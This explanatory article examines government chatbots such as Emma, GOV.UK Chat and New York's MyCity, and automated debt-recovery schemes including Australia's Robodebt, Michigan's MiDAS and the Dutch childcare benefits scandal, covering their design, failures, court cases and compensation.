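# Government chatbots and automated public services: what they show about deploying AI safely

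## What government chatbots do, how they work and what can go wrong

A government chatbot is a computer program that answers people's questions in everyday language on behalf of a public body such as a tax office, a benefits agency or a city council. People type to it on a website or in an app; the telephone version is usually called a voice bot. Emma, one of the best-known early examples, was launched by the US immigration service in December 2015, when its call centres were receiving over a million calls a month. Chatbots then spread quickly because of the pandemic. *Automated Agencies* (Blank and Osofsky, 2023), a study of automated guidance across the US federal government, cites a June 2020 count in which nearly three-quarters of US states had a chatbot. By 2026 the chatbots of three federal bodies (the tax, social security and disease control agencies) had handled more than 70 million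 interactions, according to *CIVI* (2026), a benchmark for AI answers to civic questions.

Agencies want these programs because staff are expensive, phone queues are long, and software can work through the night. The risk depends less on how advanced the software is than on how its mistakes affect people.

### Informing, routing and deciding

Some systems give people information about rules, deadlines or procedures. A wrong answer does harm later, when someone relies on it and files the wrong form or gives up a claim they could have made.

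Other systems route or triage people. They work out what a person needs and send the request to a department, a queue or a level of care. *Improving Public Service Chatbot Design and Civic Impact* (2025) looked at a city's chatbot for 311, the number for non-emergency city services in much of North America. It stressed that a case reaches the right department only if the software interprets the request correctly. A routing error can leave a person waiting even if the chatbot has told them nothing false.

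Other systems make automated decisions, in which a computer decides something about a person's money or rights, or sets the decision in motion, without a human judging the individual case. Australia's Robodebt scheme did this when it sent welfare recipients bills for money that many did not owe. These decisions can affect people who never asked the system anything. People can check a chatbot's answer before acting on it, but a wrong decision can arrive as a demand for payment that the recipient then has to get reversed.

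These categories overlap. For example, a voice bot on a benefits line both gives information and routes calls. A system that gives information can also have the effect of a refusal, because someone wrongly told that she does not qualify may never apply, and then she has no official decision to appeal. It is unclear whether governments will go from using computers to explain the law to using them to apply it, though Osofsky has said that the US tax agency may one day interpret the law for people automatically and send them the bill.

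### One benefits question, answered three ways

The programs come in three main designs, which are easiest to compare by putting the same question to each. Take a British university student who asks whether she can get Universal Credit, a monthly payment towards living costs, while she studies full-time. The official page *Universal Credit and students* gives the general rule that full-time students usually cannot, followed by exceptions, such as for a student who is responsible for a child. A separate official page, *Universal Credit further information for families*, adds that a student can claim for the length of her course if she received a Migration Notice, the letter that moves people from older benefits to Universal Credit. Suppose this student has received the letter, and so can claim, but does not realise that it matters.

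A rule-based chatbot holds a fixed set of answers that officials wrote and approved in advance, and matches each question to one of them. Emma works this way. Its software analyses the typed words, picks a topic, displays the prepared text and opens the relevant web page. The Interactive Tax Assistant of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, is a decision tree instead. The taxpayer clicks through set questions, and each path ends in a prepared conclusion. If nobody foresaw the student's situation, or if her wording doesn't resemble any entry, she gets "I don't know" or a menu. This is the typical failure of rule-based chatbots, and agencies track it closely. The immigration service reported a "success rate" for Emma of 93% in English and 90% in Spanish by 2020, after reducing the "I don't know" replies.

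Officials at one agency assured Blank and Osofsky that such a tool could not give a wrong answer because staff had vetted every text; at worst it would pick the wrong text. The professors' test of Emma makes that hard to accept. They asked whether a permanent resident could leave the United States for eight months. Emma answered that absences of under a year usually do not affect permanent residence, which is true. But an absence of between six months and a year can break the continuous residence required for citizenship, and Emma gave no warning of this, only a link to further information. Decision trees have a similar weakness. *Automating Federal Agencies*, a later article by Blank and Osofsky, describes how the IRS assistant asks for a yes or no on matters that courts dispute, such as whether an expense is "necessary" for a business. They found that it sometimes approved deductions the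 taxpayer could not lawfully take and sometimes ruled out lawful ones.

A plain large language model (LLM) works differently. A company trains it on a vast amount of text, and the model then writes a new answer to each question piece by piece, choosing a likely continuation each time. It does not look up the current rule. The student will nearly always get a fluent reply, which may well state the general rule correctly because that rule appears all over the internet. Errors are more likely in the details, such as a condition that does not exist or a rule that applies somewhere else. Presenting something false or unsupported as fact is usually called hallucination.

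*The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026), from the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, tested the accuracy of language models on more than 22,000 computer-generated questions of the kind citizens ask, each with an answer from the government's website, GOV.UK. GPT-OSS-20B wrongly limited Guardian's Allowance, a payment for people raising a child whose parents have died, to guardians of a child who has died. Qwen3-32B wrongly listed the Sure Start Maternity Grant as available in Scotland. Both are small models, well behind the best of late 2026. The institute found the models it tested generally accurate, but it was worried by how widely their answers varied in quality. A long tail of answers were significantly wrong, and the models did not reliably indicate when they lacked an answer. Accuracy fell when the researchers forced the models to be brief.

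Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) tries to cure this by making the model answer from documents. Evrópuvefur, an Icelandic service that answers questions about the European Union, shows the steps:

1. Editors choose a collection, in this case about 670 articles that experts wrote.
2. Software converts each article into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
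3. When a question comes in, the software converts it in the same way and fetches the articles whose numbers lie closest.
4. An LLM receives the question together with those articles, and writes an answer that cites them.

GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant, applies the same basic method to government guidance and adds checks (guardrails) that block unsuitable questions and answers.

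For the student, the search will probably fetch a passage on full-time study, which the model turns into a clear reply of "usually not, unless one of the following applies". If the passage about Migration Notices is on a page mostly about something else, the search may rank it too low for the model to receive it. She then reads a correct general rule, with a link to an official source, but not the exception that applies to her. A follow-up question could help, and the Government Digital Service (GDS), the British government's in-house digital team, has added such questions to GOV.UK Chat for ambiguous wording. But her question is unambiguous. It leaves out a fact that she has no reason to know is important.

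There is some evidence that chatbots fail most often at the search step. Across ten models, *CIVI* traced 72.1% of failures to this step and the rest to gaps in what the models had learned. The benchmark's 4,097 multiple-choice questions, based on 576 official web pages, are tidier than what citizens type, so the exact share may not carry over to live services.

Builders also have to decide which sources a chatbot can search. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026) put the same 287 questions to Evrópuvefur twice, once with only its own articles and once with the open web, and asked five experts to review the results. With the open web the service answered far more of the questions, but in 35% of the reviewed answers (65 of 187) the experts flagged at least one cited source, nearly always as untrustworthy or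 irrelevant. They flagged the curated articles much less often, and only for being out of date. Those articles date from 2011 to 2013 and often did not cover the question, in which case the model's reply acknowledged the gap. Asking the model to prefer a list of reputable sites only raised the share of citations to those sites from 12% to 21%.

### What "government-built" means

Almost no public body trains its own model for this work. A service counts as government-built when a public body's own team designs and runs it, but the underlying model is usually a commercial product. GOV.UK Chat is the clearest example. A team at the Government Digital Service (GDS) is building it on Anthropic's Claude models, which the team accesses through Amazon. When asked in the comments under GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) why the team had not hosted an open model itself, its lead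 product manager replied that it had tested several and had chosen based on accuracy within an acceptable waiting time.

Other services combine public and private roles differently. The state funds Evrópuvefur, the University of Iceland runs it, and Google's Gemini models write the answers. A large technology firm supplies the assistant on Portugal's gov.pt portal. The assistant opened in January 2025 and, according to *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* (2026), draws on the portal's pages about more than 2,300 public services. Blank and Osofsky found that US federal agencies often buy the basic platform from an outside company and then write the questions and answers themselves. Labelling a service public or private therefore explains little unless one also knows who chose the sources, wrote the instructions, tested the answers and can change them. Osofsky says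 in UNC School of Law's *Automated Government Systems Help Millions Access Legal Guidance, but Accuracy Concerns Remain* (2025) that two or three staff typically build and maintain a tool that millions consult, while the lawyers who normally write an agency's guidance often know little about it.

### Why a government's mistake is different

An airline's chatbot can also give customers the wrong rule. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. A man had booked flights after his grandmother's death because of a message from the airline's chatbot that he could apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. The policy on the airline's website did not allow this. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's message and that he could have found the correct rule by clicking a link. The tribunal rejected both arguments,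 saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another, and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *OPM v. Richmond* (1990) predates chatbots but governs the kind of mistake they make. A former civilian employee of the Navy asked Navy staff how much he could earn without losing his disability pension. They gave him the wrong limit, he earned too much, and he lost six months of payments. The Court held that he had no right to the money, despite the bad advice, because the Treasury may pay out only what a statute authorises. The comparison with the Air Canada case is limited because the two cases come from different countries. British law is slightly more favourable to people who are misled, since the tax authority can be bound by its own wrong advice if relying on it was reasonable and enforcing the law would be so unfair as to abuse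 its power. The consumer organisation Which? doubts that this would help someone misled by GOV.UK Chat, because the app keeps telling people to check the official page. A link to the correct information did not protect Air Canada, but here it would count against the user, who would still owe the tax and perhaps a penalty.

People are also more inclined to believe a government. Government Digital Service's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) reports that some test participants thought the answers could not be wrong because the information came from GOV.UK. After the team rewrote its warnings, just under 80% of participants understood that the answers might be inaccurate, so about one in five still did not. People also cannot switch to another tax office as they could to another airline. Those who rely most on the free official tool tend to be people who cannot afford a lawyer or tax adviser,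 and they are the least likely to spot an error. A warning shifts the risk onto them without improving the answer. UNC School of Government's *Unpacking the Potential Risks of Generative AI Chatbots on Local Government Websites* recommends such warnings but reasonably questions how useful a chatbot is if people must verify everything it produces.

### Five tests of safety

Safety for a public service therefore involves more than accuracy. Five tests cover most of it, and a service can pass one while failing another.

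1. Answers are correct and complete. GDS scores the two separately, as Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains: every fact must match the official source, and no necessary detail may be missing. "Usually not" would pass on accuracy for the student with the Migration Notice and fail on completeness. Small failure rates matter at this scale. The IRS's automated tools respond to tens of millions of inquiries a year, so an error rate of 10% would mean millions of wrong answers.

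2. The system stops or hands over when it cannot help. GDS holds that a partial answer, or none, is better than a misleading one. Common performance measures push the other way, because an agency that rewards a low "I don't know" rate gives its builders a reason to supply an answer regardless. Stopping is also only half of the test. In March 2026 GOV.UK Chat still had no way to pass a person on to an adviser.

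3. People can notice errors, appeal against them and have them undone. For that they need a record. Blank and Osofsky found no federal agency that published an archive of its tool's past answers, so a person who had acted on last year's text might have no means of proving what it was. They proposed dated answers, downloadable transcripts and protection from penalties for anyone who had reasonably relied on the tool. The Administrative Conference of the United States, the federal body that commissioned their study, adopted 20 of their recommendations but not the protection from penalties.

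4. Personal data stays protected. Questions about benefits invite people to type in their illnesses, debts and immigration status. GOV.UK Chat keeps phone numbers and bank details out of its logs but lets salaries through, and holds the logs for 12 months, according to Which?. This test pulls against completeness. Emma gives general answers partly because it has no information about who is asking, and the immigration service has suggested that more personal answers might require it to verify users' identities first.

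5. Officials do not bend answers for political ends. Whoever runs the service controls its sources and its hidden instructions, and a reader cannot see either. Evrópuvefur's arrangement is one defence. The state gives it money but has no say over its content, which mattered in 2026 as Iceland approached a referendum on reopening membership talks with the European Union. Einarsson and colleagues were cautious even about well-meant lists of approved sources, since a public body that decides what its chatbot may read is already making an editorial choice.

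## Automated debt recovery in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands

The worst documented harm from automation in public services came from debt recovery systems, none of which was a chatbot. In Australia, the US state of Michigan and the Netherlands, agencies used computers to identify people who might have been overpaid benefits, then left them to prove that they had not been. This took very little technology; the Australian scheme's central calculation was a division that a clerk could do on paper. In late 2026 the Australian and Dutch governments were still paying for the damage.

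### How Robodebt turned a tax record into a debt

Australians on unemployment or student benefits report their earnings every fortnight to Centrelink, the federal benefits office, which uses them to set that fortnight's payment. The tax office records the total that each employer paid a worker over the year. A mismatch between the two can mean that someone hid earnings, or only that the records cover different periods. Centrelink staff therefore used to pick out the most suspicious mismatches, about 20,000 a year, ask employers for payroll records where necessary, and work out what each person had earned each fortnight.

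In May 2015 the government adopted a budget package that it expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly by matching income records on a much larger scale. The figure comes from the overview of a later Royal Commission (a public inquiry with power to compel witnesses), which barnoldlaw (2023), a law blog, reproduces. The press later named the scheme Robodebt. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, it began as a pilot in 2015 and went after supposed overpayments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year. From mid-2016 a website took over most of the staff's work:

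1. Software compares the tax office's annual figure with the total that the person declared to Centrelink, and flags a gap.
2. The Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, writes to the person and asks her to confirm or correct the tax office's figure online.
3. If she enters her pay for each fortnight and can back it up with payslips or bank statements, the software uses her figures.
4. If she does not reply, or accepts the annual total without adding detail, the software spreads that total evenly over the period of employment on the employer's form. Often this was the full year, or 26 fortnights.
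5. The software recalculates her benefit from the averaged income. It treats the difference between that and what she received as a debt, often with a 10% recovery fee on top.
6. The department takes the money out of her benefits or tax refund, or passes the debt to a private collection firm.

Because nobody checked cases individually, the department could start as many as 20,000 a week, the number staff had once handled in a year.

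The scheme also reversed the burden of proof. An agency that claims a debt normally has to show that the debt exists. The department had only an annual income total and could not tell from it what anyone earned in a particular fortnight, so it relied on recipients to supply the missing evidence. Centrelink had advised people to keep their payslips for six months, but it now asked for payslips up to six years old, sometimes from employers that had closed. In early 2017 the department said that about 20% of people who received a first letter turned out to owe nothing. That figure understates the errors because it counts only people who managed to explain the gap. Those who could not, or who never saw the letter, were recorded as debtors.

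### One false debt, step by step

Suppose a single woman without children earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job, and then spends 13 fortnights on Newstart Allowance, then the main unemployment benefit. She earns nothing while on benefit and reports this truthfully. Her employer's form gives the whole financial year as the period of employment. The software divides the tax office's figure of A$26,000 by 26 to get A$1,000 a fortnight.

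From September 2016 Newstart paid her A$528.70 a fortnight. A recipient could earn A$104 before losing any of it. She then lost 50 cents for each dollar between A$104 and A$254, and 60 cents for each dollar above that. Applying these rates to all 13 fortnights, and leaving out small extras such as the Energy Supplement and Working Credit (an allowance for people returning to work), gives this result:

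| | Her real income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income in each fortnight on benefit | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Reduction at 50 cents (A$104 to A$254) | A$0 | A$75.00 |
| Reduction at 60 cents (above A$254) | A$0 | A$447.60 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | A$528.70 | A$6.10 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | A$6,873.10 | A$79.30 |

The difference is A$6,793.80, or roughly A$6,800. With the recovery fee it comes to almost A$7,500. She owes none of it.

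Averaging does no harm when a person earns the same amount every fortnight, and it can err in the recipient's favour. Someone on benefits all year who earns A$200 every other fortnight should lose A$48 each time, but her average of A$100 is below the A$104 limit, so the software would deduct nothing. However, many benefit recipients, such as students, casual staff and seasonal workers, move between work and benefits within a year, and they face large false debts like those in the table.

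### Warnings inside the government

In late 2014, before the scheme began, a lawyer in the Department of Social Services, which sets benefits policy, advised that averaging did not fit the Social Security Act, under which income counts in the fortnight in which a person earns or receives it. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 nevertheless stated that no change in the law was necessary. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC)'s *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* provided part of the explanation eleven years later. The NACC found that Mark Withnell, a senior official in the Department of Human Services, had intentionally misled officers of the Department of Social Services while the proposal was being prepared.

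Newspapers reported many complaints around New Year 2017, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry. In an April report, the Ombudsman criticised the unclear letters and the burden on recipients, but did not settle whether averaging was lawful. Officials later cited the report to defend the scheme. The NACC found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary in the Department of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the inquiry.

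Appeals did not stop Robodebt. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* cites numerous first-level decisions of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal that rejected income averaging while the scheme continued until 2019. Each ruling cleared only one person's debt. The department did not appeal to the tribunal's second level, where a decision would normally have become public, so other recipients could not learn that the tribunal kept rejecting the method. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz sent the Department of Social Services draft advice that the debts had no proper legal basis, and officials never asked for a final version.

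### Amato, the refunds and two settlements

Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, then took cases to the Federal Court. Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, sued in early 2019, but the department recalculated her debt as zero before a judge could rule on it. In a second case, the department had claimed about A$2,750 from Deanna Amato and taken her tax refund. The government conceded in November 2019, and the court declared, with both sides' consent, that the demand was invalid because the department had no material capable of showing that Amato owed the money. A recipient's failure to respond did not make averaged income evidence of a debt. About a week before the declaration, the government had stopped raising debts based on averaging alone.

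In 2020, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, the government settled a class action, reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, and apologised through Prime Minister Scott Morrison, who had been minister for social services when the scheme began.

Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved the settlement in June 2021. He recorded that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. According to The New Daily's *‘Shameful chapter’* (2021), he thought it should have been obvious that many benefit recipients have no stable income. But he was not convinced that the government had known from the start that the scheme was unlawful, and said that a "stuff-up" is usually more likely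 than a conspiracy.

Counts of victims vary because they cover different groups. The class action had 648,000 members, not all of whom qualified for payment, and the Prime Minister of Australia put the number of victims at more than 500,000 in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Murphy's 433,000 is the most useful figure for judging the method because it covers people with averaged debts.

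The Royal Commission's findings gave Gordon Legal, the class action's lawyers, reason to reopen the case. They appealed in September 2024, and the parties agreed to a new settlement, which the Federal Court approved on 23 June 2026. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* explains that the government pays a further A$475 million in compensation, A$13.5 million in legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration. This is on top of the refunds and about A$112 million that group members received in 2022. According to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026), about 125,000 registered claimants share the new compensation, which averages A$3,800 each. Gordon Legal expects to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, while people who chose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028. The scheme, which was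 supposed to save A$1.7 billion, has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion.

### The Royal Commission and its aftermath

Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, led the Royal Commission into the Robodebt scheme and reported in July 2023. According to the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), which reprints her preface, the Commission heard 115 witnesses and received more than 958,000 government documents. The witnesses included mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. Holmes had expected to explain how such an unreliable method became policy, and was startled by how many other ways the scheme had failed the public. The Commission found that income averaging, as the government used it, was inaccurate and did not comply with the law on calculating income. It called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The Department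 of Social Services' *Government response to Robodebt Royal Commission* repeats this description.

On automation, the Commission recommended one legal framework for automated decisions across government and a clear way for people to seek a review. It said agencies should explain in plain language on their websites how their systems work, and let independent experts examine the rules and algorithms. It also recommended that a public body monitor and audit the systems. In November 2023 the government accepted every recommendation, fully or in principle, except a closing proposal to open up Cabinet documents.

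The law has changed piece by piece since then. The NACC considers the changes to the budget process and to agencies' dealings with the Ombudsman complete. The Attorney-General's Department opened a consultation on the general framework in November 2024. The Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Act 2024 creates a narrower duty. From 10 December 2026, federal agencies and most larger companies must describe in their privacy policies any automated decisions that use personal information and could significantly affect someone's rights or interests. A benefit recipient could learn from this that a computer was involved, but she would gain no right to a human decision. The duty also would not have stopped Centrelink from claiming a debt it could not prove.

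Holding individuals to account took longer. The Royal Commission had referred six people to the NACC in a sealed section of its report. In June 2024 the NACC declined to investigate them, saying the Royal Commission had already fully explored their conduct, Curtis reported in *National Anti-Corruption Commission drops investigation into six robodebt bureaucrats*. It reversed its decision after the inspector who oversees it criticised how it had reached that decision, and it began investigating in April 2025. In March 2026 it published findings that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It did not refer either of them to prosecutors, because key admissions they had made to investigators cannot be used as evidence in a criminal trial.

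The NACC made no finding of corrupt conduct against the other four, whom Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in robodebt rollout* names as Catherine Halbert, Annette Musolino, Kathryn Campbell and Morrison. Whether someone acted corruptly is a narrower question than whether they performed their duties properly. The Royal Commission had found that Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled by failing to ask why the need for a new law was no longer in the proposal, a finding he rejects. In 2024, a separate Australian Public Service Commission inquiry found that 12 current and former officials had broken the public service's code of conduct 97 times.

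### MiDAS: fraud findings without a person

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency went further than Centrelink by automating fraud accusations. In October 2013 it launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which private contractors had built for about US$47 million. Around the same time, it reduced its staff by about a third.

The system compared claimants' reports to the agency with employers' reports, which included quarterly wages. A discrepancy was enough to start a fraud case. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a lawsuit against the contractors, a federal appeals court described one of the rules, which the agency called income spreading. The software averaged a claimant's pay over the weeks of a quarter and treated her as a fraudster if she had reported no income for any week of a quarter in which she had earned something. A worker who earned US$6,500 in five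 weeks and then lost her job would appear to have earned US$500 in each of the 13 weeks, including those in which she truthfully reported nothing. Robodebt made the same mistake over a longer period, but without the accusation of dishonesty.

MiDAS then posted a multiple-choice questionnaire, usually to the claimant's online account, which included a question about whether she had intentionally given false information. She had ten days to reply, though many of these claimants had stopped claiming months or years earlier and no longer checked their accounts. If she did not answer, or chose certain answers, the software recorded, with no employee review required, that she had knowingly misled the agency.

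Michigan law at the time allowed the agency to reclaim the benefit and add a fine of up to four times the amount, with 12% annual interest. Someone accused over US$2,000 in benefits could therefore owe US$10,000 before interest. The agency could also seize tax refunds and take up to a quarter of a person's wages. Its penalty fund grew from about US$3 million in 2011 to more than US$150 million in 2016.

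After claimants sued in federal court in 2015, the agency stopped making automatic findings and reviewed those it had made up to August of that year. In an early batch of 22,427 cases, 93% of the findings were wrong. The full review, finished in 2017, found that 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings made by the software alone were wrong. Of another 22,589 in which an employee had played some part, 44% were still wrong. A finding counted as wrong if the agency could not support the claim of fraud on review, although some of these people may still have received too much money through an honest mistake. The two groups probably differed in other ways too, so the 41-point gap does not measure the effect of staff involvement alone.

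The agency had refunded about US$21 million by August 2017. It settled the federal case that year, agreeing not to make fraud findings without human review, and the state legislature later cut the penalties. Compensation for the harm took much longer, because Michigan argued that claimants could not sue the state for damages. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled four to three that they could, since the state had allegedly taken their property without a fair hearing. The state then settled for US$20 million, and a judge gave final approval in early 2024. The money went to about 3,000 people whose wages, refunds or other payments the agency had seized.

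### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Working parents in the Netherlands can claim a benefit that covers most of the cost of a nursery or childminder. The tax authority pays it in advance, based on the parents' estimates, and settles the account after the year ends. In 2013, after journalists revealed that Bulgarian gangs had been claiming Dutch benefits, politicians demanded stricter action against fraud.

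The authority had just started using a risk-scoring model trained on past applications to identify those likely to contain errors. Each month the model scored the current applications, and staff examined those with the highest scores. One indicator was whether the applicant held Dutch citizenship. Amnesty International concluded in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that this raised the scores of non-Dutch applicants, and that the staff who received a high-scoring file got no explanation for the score. Officials also used nationality directly. When they suspected some Ghanaian applicants, they searched the records for all other Ghanaian applicants.

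The model selected families for checks, but what ruined them was the authority's all-or-nothing reading of the law on childcare benefit. If a family received €10,000 in a year and had to pay €1,000 of the childcare costs itself, but could prove only €900 of that, the authority would reclaim the whole €10,000. The Council of State, the country's highest court for such cases, accepted this reading until October 2019, when it ruled that the authority could reclaim a proportionate amount instead. Where officials recorded intent or gross negligence, they also refused the family a normal repayment plan, so a missing receipt could lead to bankruptcy or the loss of a home.

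The authority was warned early enough to prevent some of this harm. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised its harsh treatment of 232 families who had used a single childminding agency. That year Sandra Palmen, then a legal adviser at the authority and now the state secretary in charge of compensating the victims, wrote a memo concluding that it had acted unlawfully in that case and should compensate the parents. Her superiors did not act on the memo, which became public only in 2020. That December a parliamentary committee found that the authority had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021.

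The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority twice. In December 2021 it imposed a fine of €2.75 million because the tax authority had kept data on dual nationality that it should have deleted, and had used nationality to look for organised fraud and as an indicator in the risk model. In April 2022 it imposed another €3.7 million over a separate blacklist on which officials had recorded suspicions about more than 270,000 people, often without good grounds. Both fines moved money within the state, and they look small beside the cost of putting things right.

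*Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie Toeslagen* (Palmen, 2026) reports that by the end of 2025, 69,577 parents had applied for compensation and the government had recognised 43,753 of them as victims. Each receives at least €30,000, and the average award was about €40,400. Human checks have proved unreliable here as well. About 14,740 of the recognised victims, or one in three, did not pass the first, quicker test and were recognised only after an official examined their file in detail and listened to their account.

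Parents with larger losses can claim extra damages. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter to parliament of 3 July, reported more than 20,000 such claims and expected about 26,000 in total. The government wants every eligible parent to have an offer by the end of 2027. Its answers to the Eerste Kamer (2026), the Dutch senate, called that date achievable but warned that slow handling of parents' objections could put it under pressure. One of the two main routes, a foundation that Princess Laurentien set up, was handling about 300 claims a month in September 2026 and needed to handle at least 675, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). In an October letter, which 1848.nl published as *Versnellingsmaatregelen afhandeling bezwaar en aanvullende schade*, the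 state secretary repeated that the target was under pressure.

There is also a dispute over whether the government has compensated too many people. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* describes a June 2026 report by the newspaper NRC, based on seven insiders and internal documents, that at least 20,000 recipients were not really victims. Much of the dispute concerns parents whose benefit the authority had stopped because, it said, they never answered its letters. For years it could not show that it had sent any. Records of the mailings do exist, but Palmen replied that they prove only that a standard letter went out, not whether or how the parent responded. She called NRC's account incorrect and incomplete, and refused to reopen the cases because that would put every family through the assessment again. Her objection to the evidence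 is sound, but it also means that nobody can say how many of the awards were mistaken.

The harm to children is still before the courts. On 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm suffered by the children of one affected parent (Blik op nieuws, *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden*). Within days, three members of parliament, van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, put questions to the state secretary about the ruling (*Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, 2026). Some children of affected parents had ended up in foster care. Officials had promised to reassess the files of all the children taken from their homes, but that will not happen for now, according to EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026).

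### Software, law and managers

One way to separate the causes is to ask what would have remained if the software had worked perfectly or had never existed.

Australia would still have had its unlawful method without the software, because staff were already using averaging in the 2015 pilot, before the website opened. The software added scale and a design that treated silence as agreement. The department could not have sent 20,000 letters a week if staff had had to examine each case first. Software caused more of the harm in Michigan, because its programmed rules inferred an intention to deceive from a difference between two records. But a statute set the fourfold fine, which turned wrong findings into debts people could not pay. Software played the smallest part in the Netherlands. A model with no nationality indicator would have spared many foreign parents an unjustified check. That would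 have been an important improvement, but the model would also have subjected other families to the same all-or-nothing rule.

Financial incentives help explain why managers failed in all three cases. The Australian government had budgeted for the savings before the scheme started. Michigan's agency collected the penalties its own system imposed, and the Dutch fraud teams had to recover enough to cover their own costs. An official who questioned a scheme's legality also threatened a revenue target. In Australia and the Netherlands, government lawyers had accurately described the problem in writing years before a court or parliament forced a change.

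Human review, the usual remedy, looks weak on this evidence. Michigan's employees took part in thousands of wrong accusations, and Dutch staff made the reclaim decisions themselves. A rule against purely automated decisions, such as the one in the European Union's data protection law, would therefore probably have changed little for most Dutch families. An employee who receives a flagged file with no reasons, and who works under a rule that presumes guilt, has little to check. Requiring the agency to have evidence of the debt before it sends a demand would have done more. It would have stopped both Robodebt and income spreading, because an average is not evidence of what someone earned in a given week.

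The burden of proof can shift back onto victims even when they are being compensated. Dutch parents who choose the new individual calculation of their damages have to show that the benefits affair plausibly caused each loss, whereas the standard route assumes that it did.

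## New York City's MyCity business chatbot

New York City's chatbot could only give information, so the danger was that a business owner would follow a wrong answer and break the law. Mayor Eric Adams's administration announced it on 16 October 2023 as a pilot within MyCity, an online portal that was supposed to become a single entry point for all city services. The business site seems to have gone live a few weeks earlier.

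The city's Office of Technology and Innovation (OTI) led the work on the chatbot, with help from outside companies and the Department of Small Business Services. It ran on Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, and used OpenAI's language models. It was meant to answer questions using more than 2,000 city web pages about licences, permits, regulations and ways to avoid fines.

Adams presented this restriction as the safeguard. According to a transcript from the New York City Mayor's Office (2023), he warned that an AI searching the whole internet would pick up misinformation, and promised that this one would give only accurate information. But approved sources help only if the software fetches the right page and the model keeps to it. The launch demonstration was not much of a test of this. An official asked how to start a restaurant, which calls for a general list of steps, but many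 of the questions that get owners into trouble have a yes or no answer that depends on local law.

### Unlawful advice

On 29 March 2024 The Markup, a non-profit news outlet, published tests of the chatbot with THE CITY, a local newsroom, in *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law By This NYC AI Chatbot*. Reporters asked the chatbot questions that a landlord, restaurant owner or employer might have. Over the following week, other journalists repeated some of the questions and added new ones. The table compares four answers with the rules that applied.

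| Question | Chatbot's answer | Actual rule |
|---|---|---|
| Must landlords accept tenants who pay with housing vouchers? | No | City law has banned discrimination by lawful source of income, including rental assistance, since 2008. There is a minor exception for small buildings where the landlord or the landlord's family lives. |
| Can a restaurant refuse cash? | Yes, no city regulation requires businesses to accept it | Since 19 November 2020 stores have had to accept cash, and they cannot charge more for it. |
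| Can an employer take a share of workers' tips? | Yes | No, although employers can sometimes count tips towards the minimum wage. |
| What is the minimum wage? | US$15 an hour | US$16 an hour from 2024 |

The chatbot also answered that employers did not have to tell staff about schedule changes and that funeral homes could conceal their prices. It told Rosalind Black, housing director of Legal Services NYC, which gives free legal help, that a landlord could lock out a tenant and charge any rent. Landlords cannot legally lock out anyone who has lived in a home for 30 days, and rents are limited in the city's many rent-stabilised flats. The Markup found similar errors in other languages.

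A few days later, *New York City's AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break the law* (Offenhartz, 2024) reported that the chatbot had said an employer could fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment and a restaurant could serve cheese that a rat had bitten. The rat answer was the most absurd but probably not the most dangerous, since few restaurant owners would believe it. The answer about cash sounds reasonable and is correct in much of the United States.

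Answers also changed when people repeated a question. The chatbot once correctly told a Markup reporter that landlords had to accept vouchers, but when ten of her colleagues each asked the same question, all ten got the wrong answer. Quartz, a business news site, got the right one. The chatbot told a tenants' lawyer that New Yorkers could not withhold rent if their landlord refused to make repairs. Reporters then asked his exact question twice, and both replies were very different from his. Such errors are hard to catch because an official who checks an answer once may see the correct version while the next user gets the false one.

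The journalists chose questions they expected to matter, so their tests show that the chatbot made serious errors, but not how often. They could not establish whether anyone had acted on the advice, although a restaurant association said a business owner had told it about mistakes.

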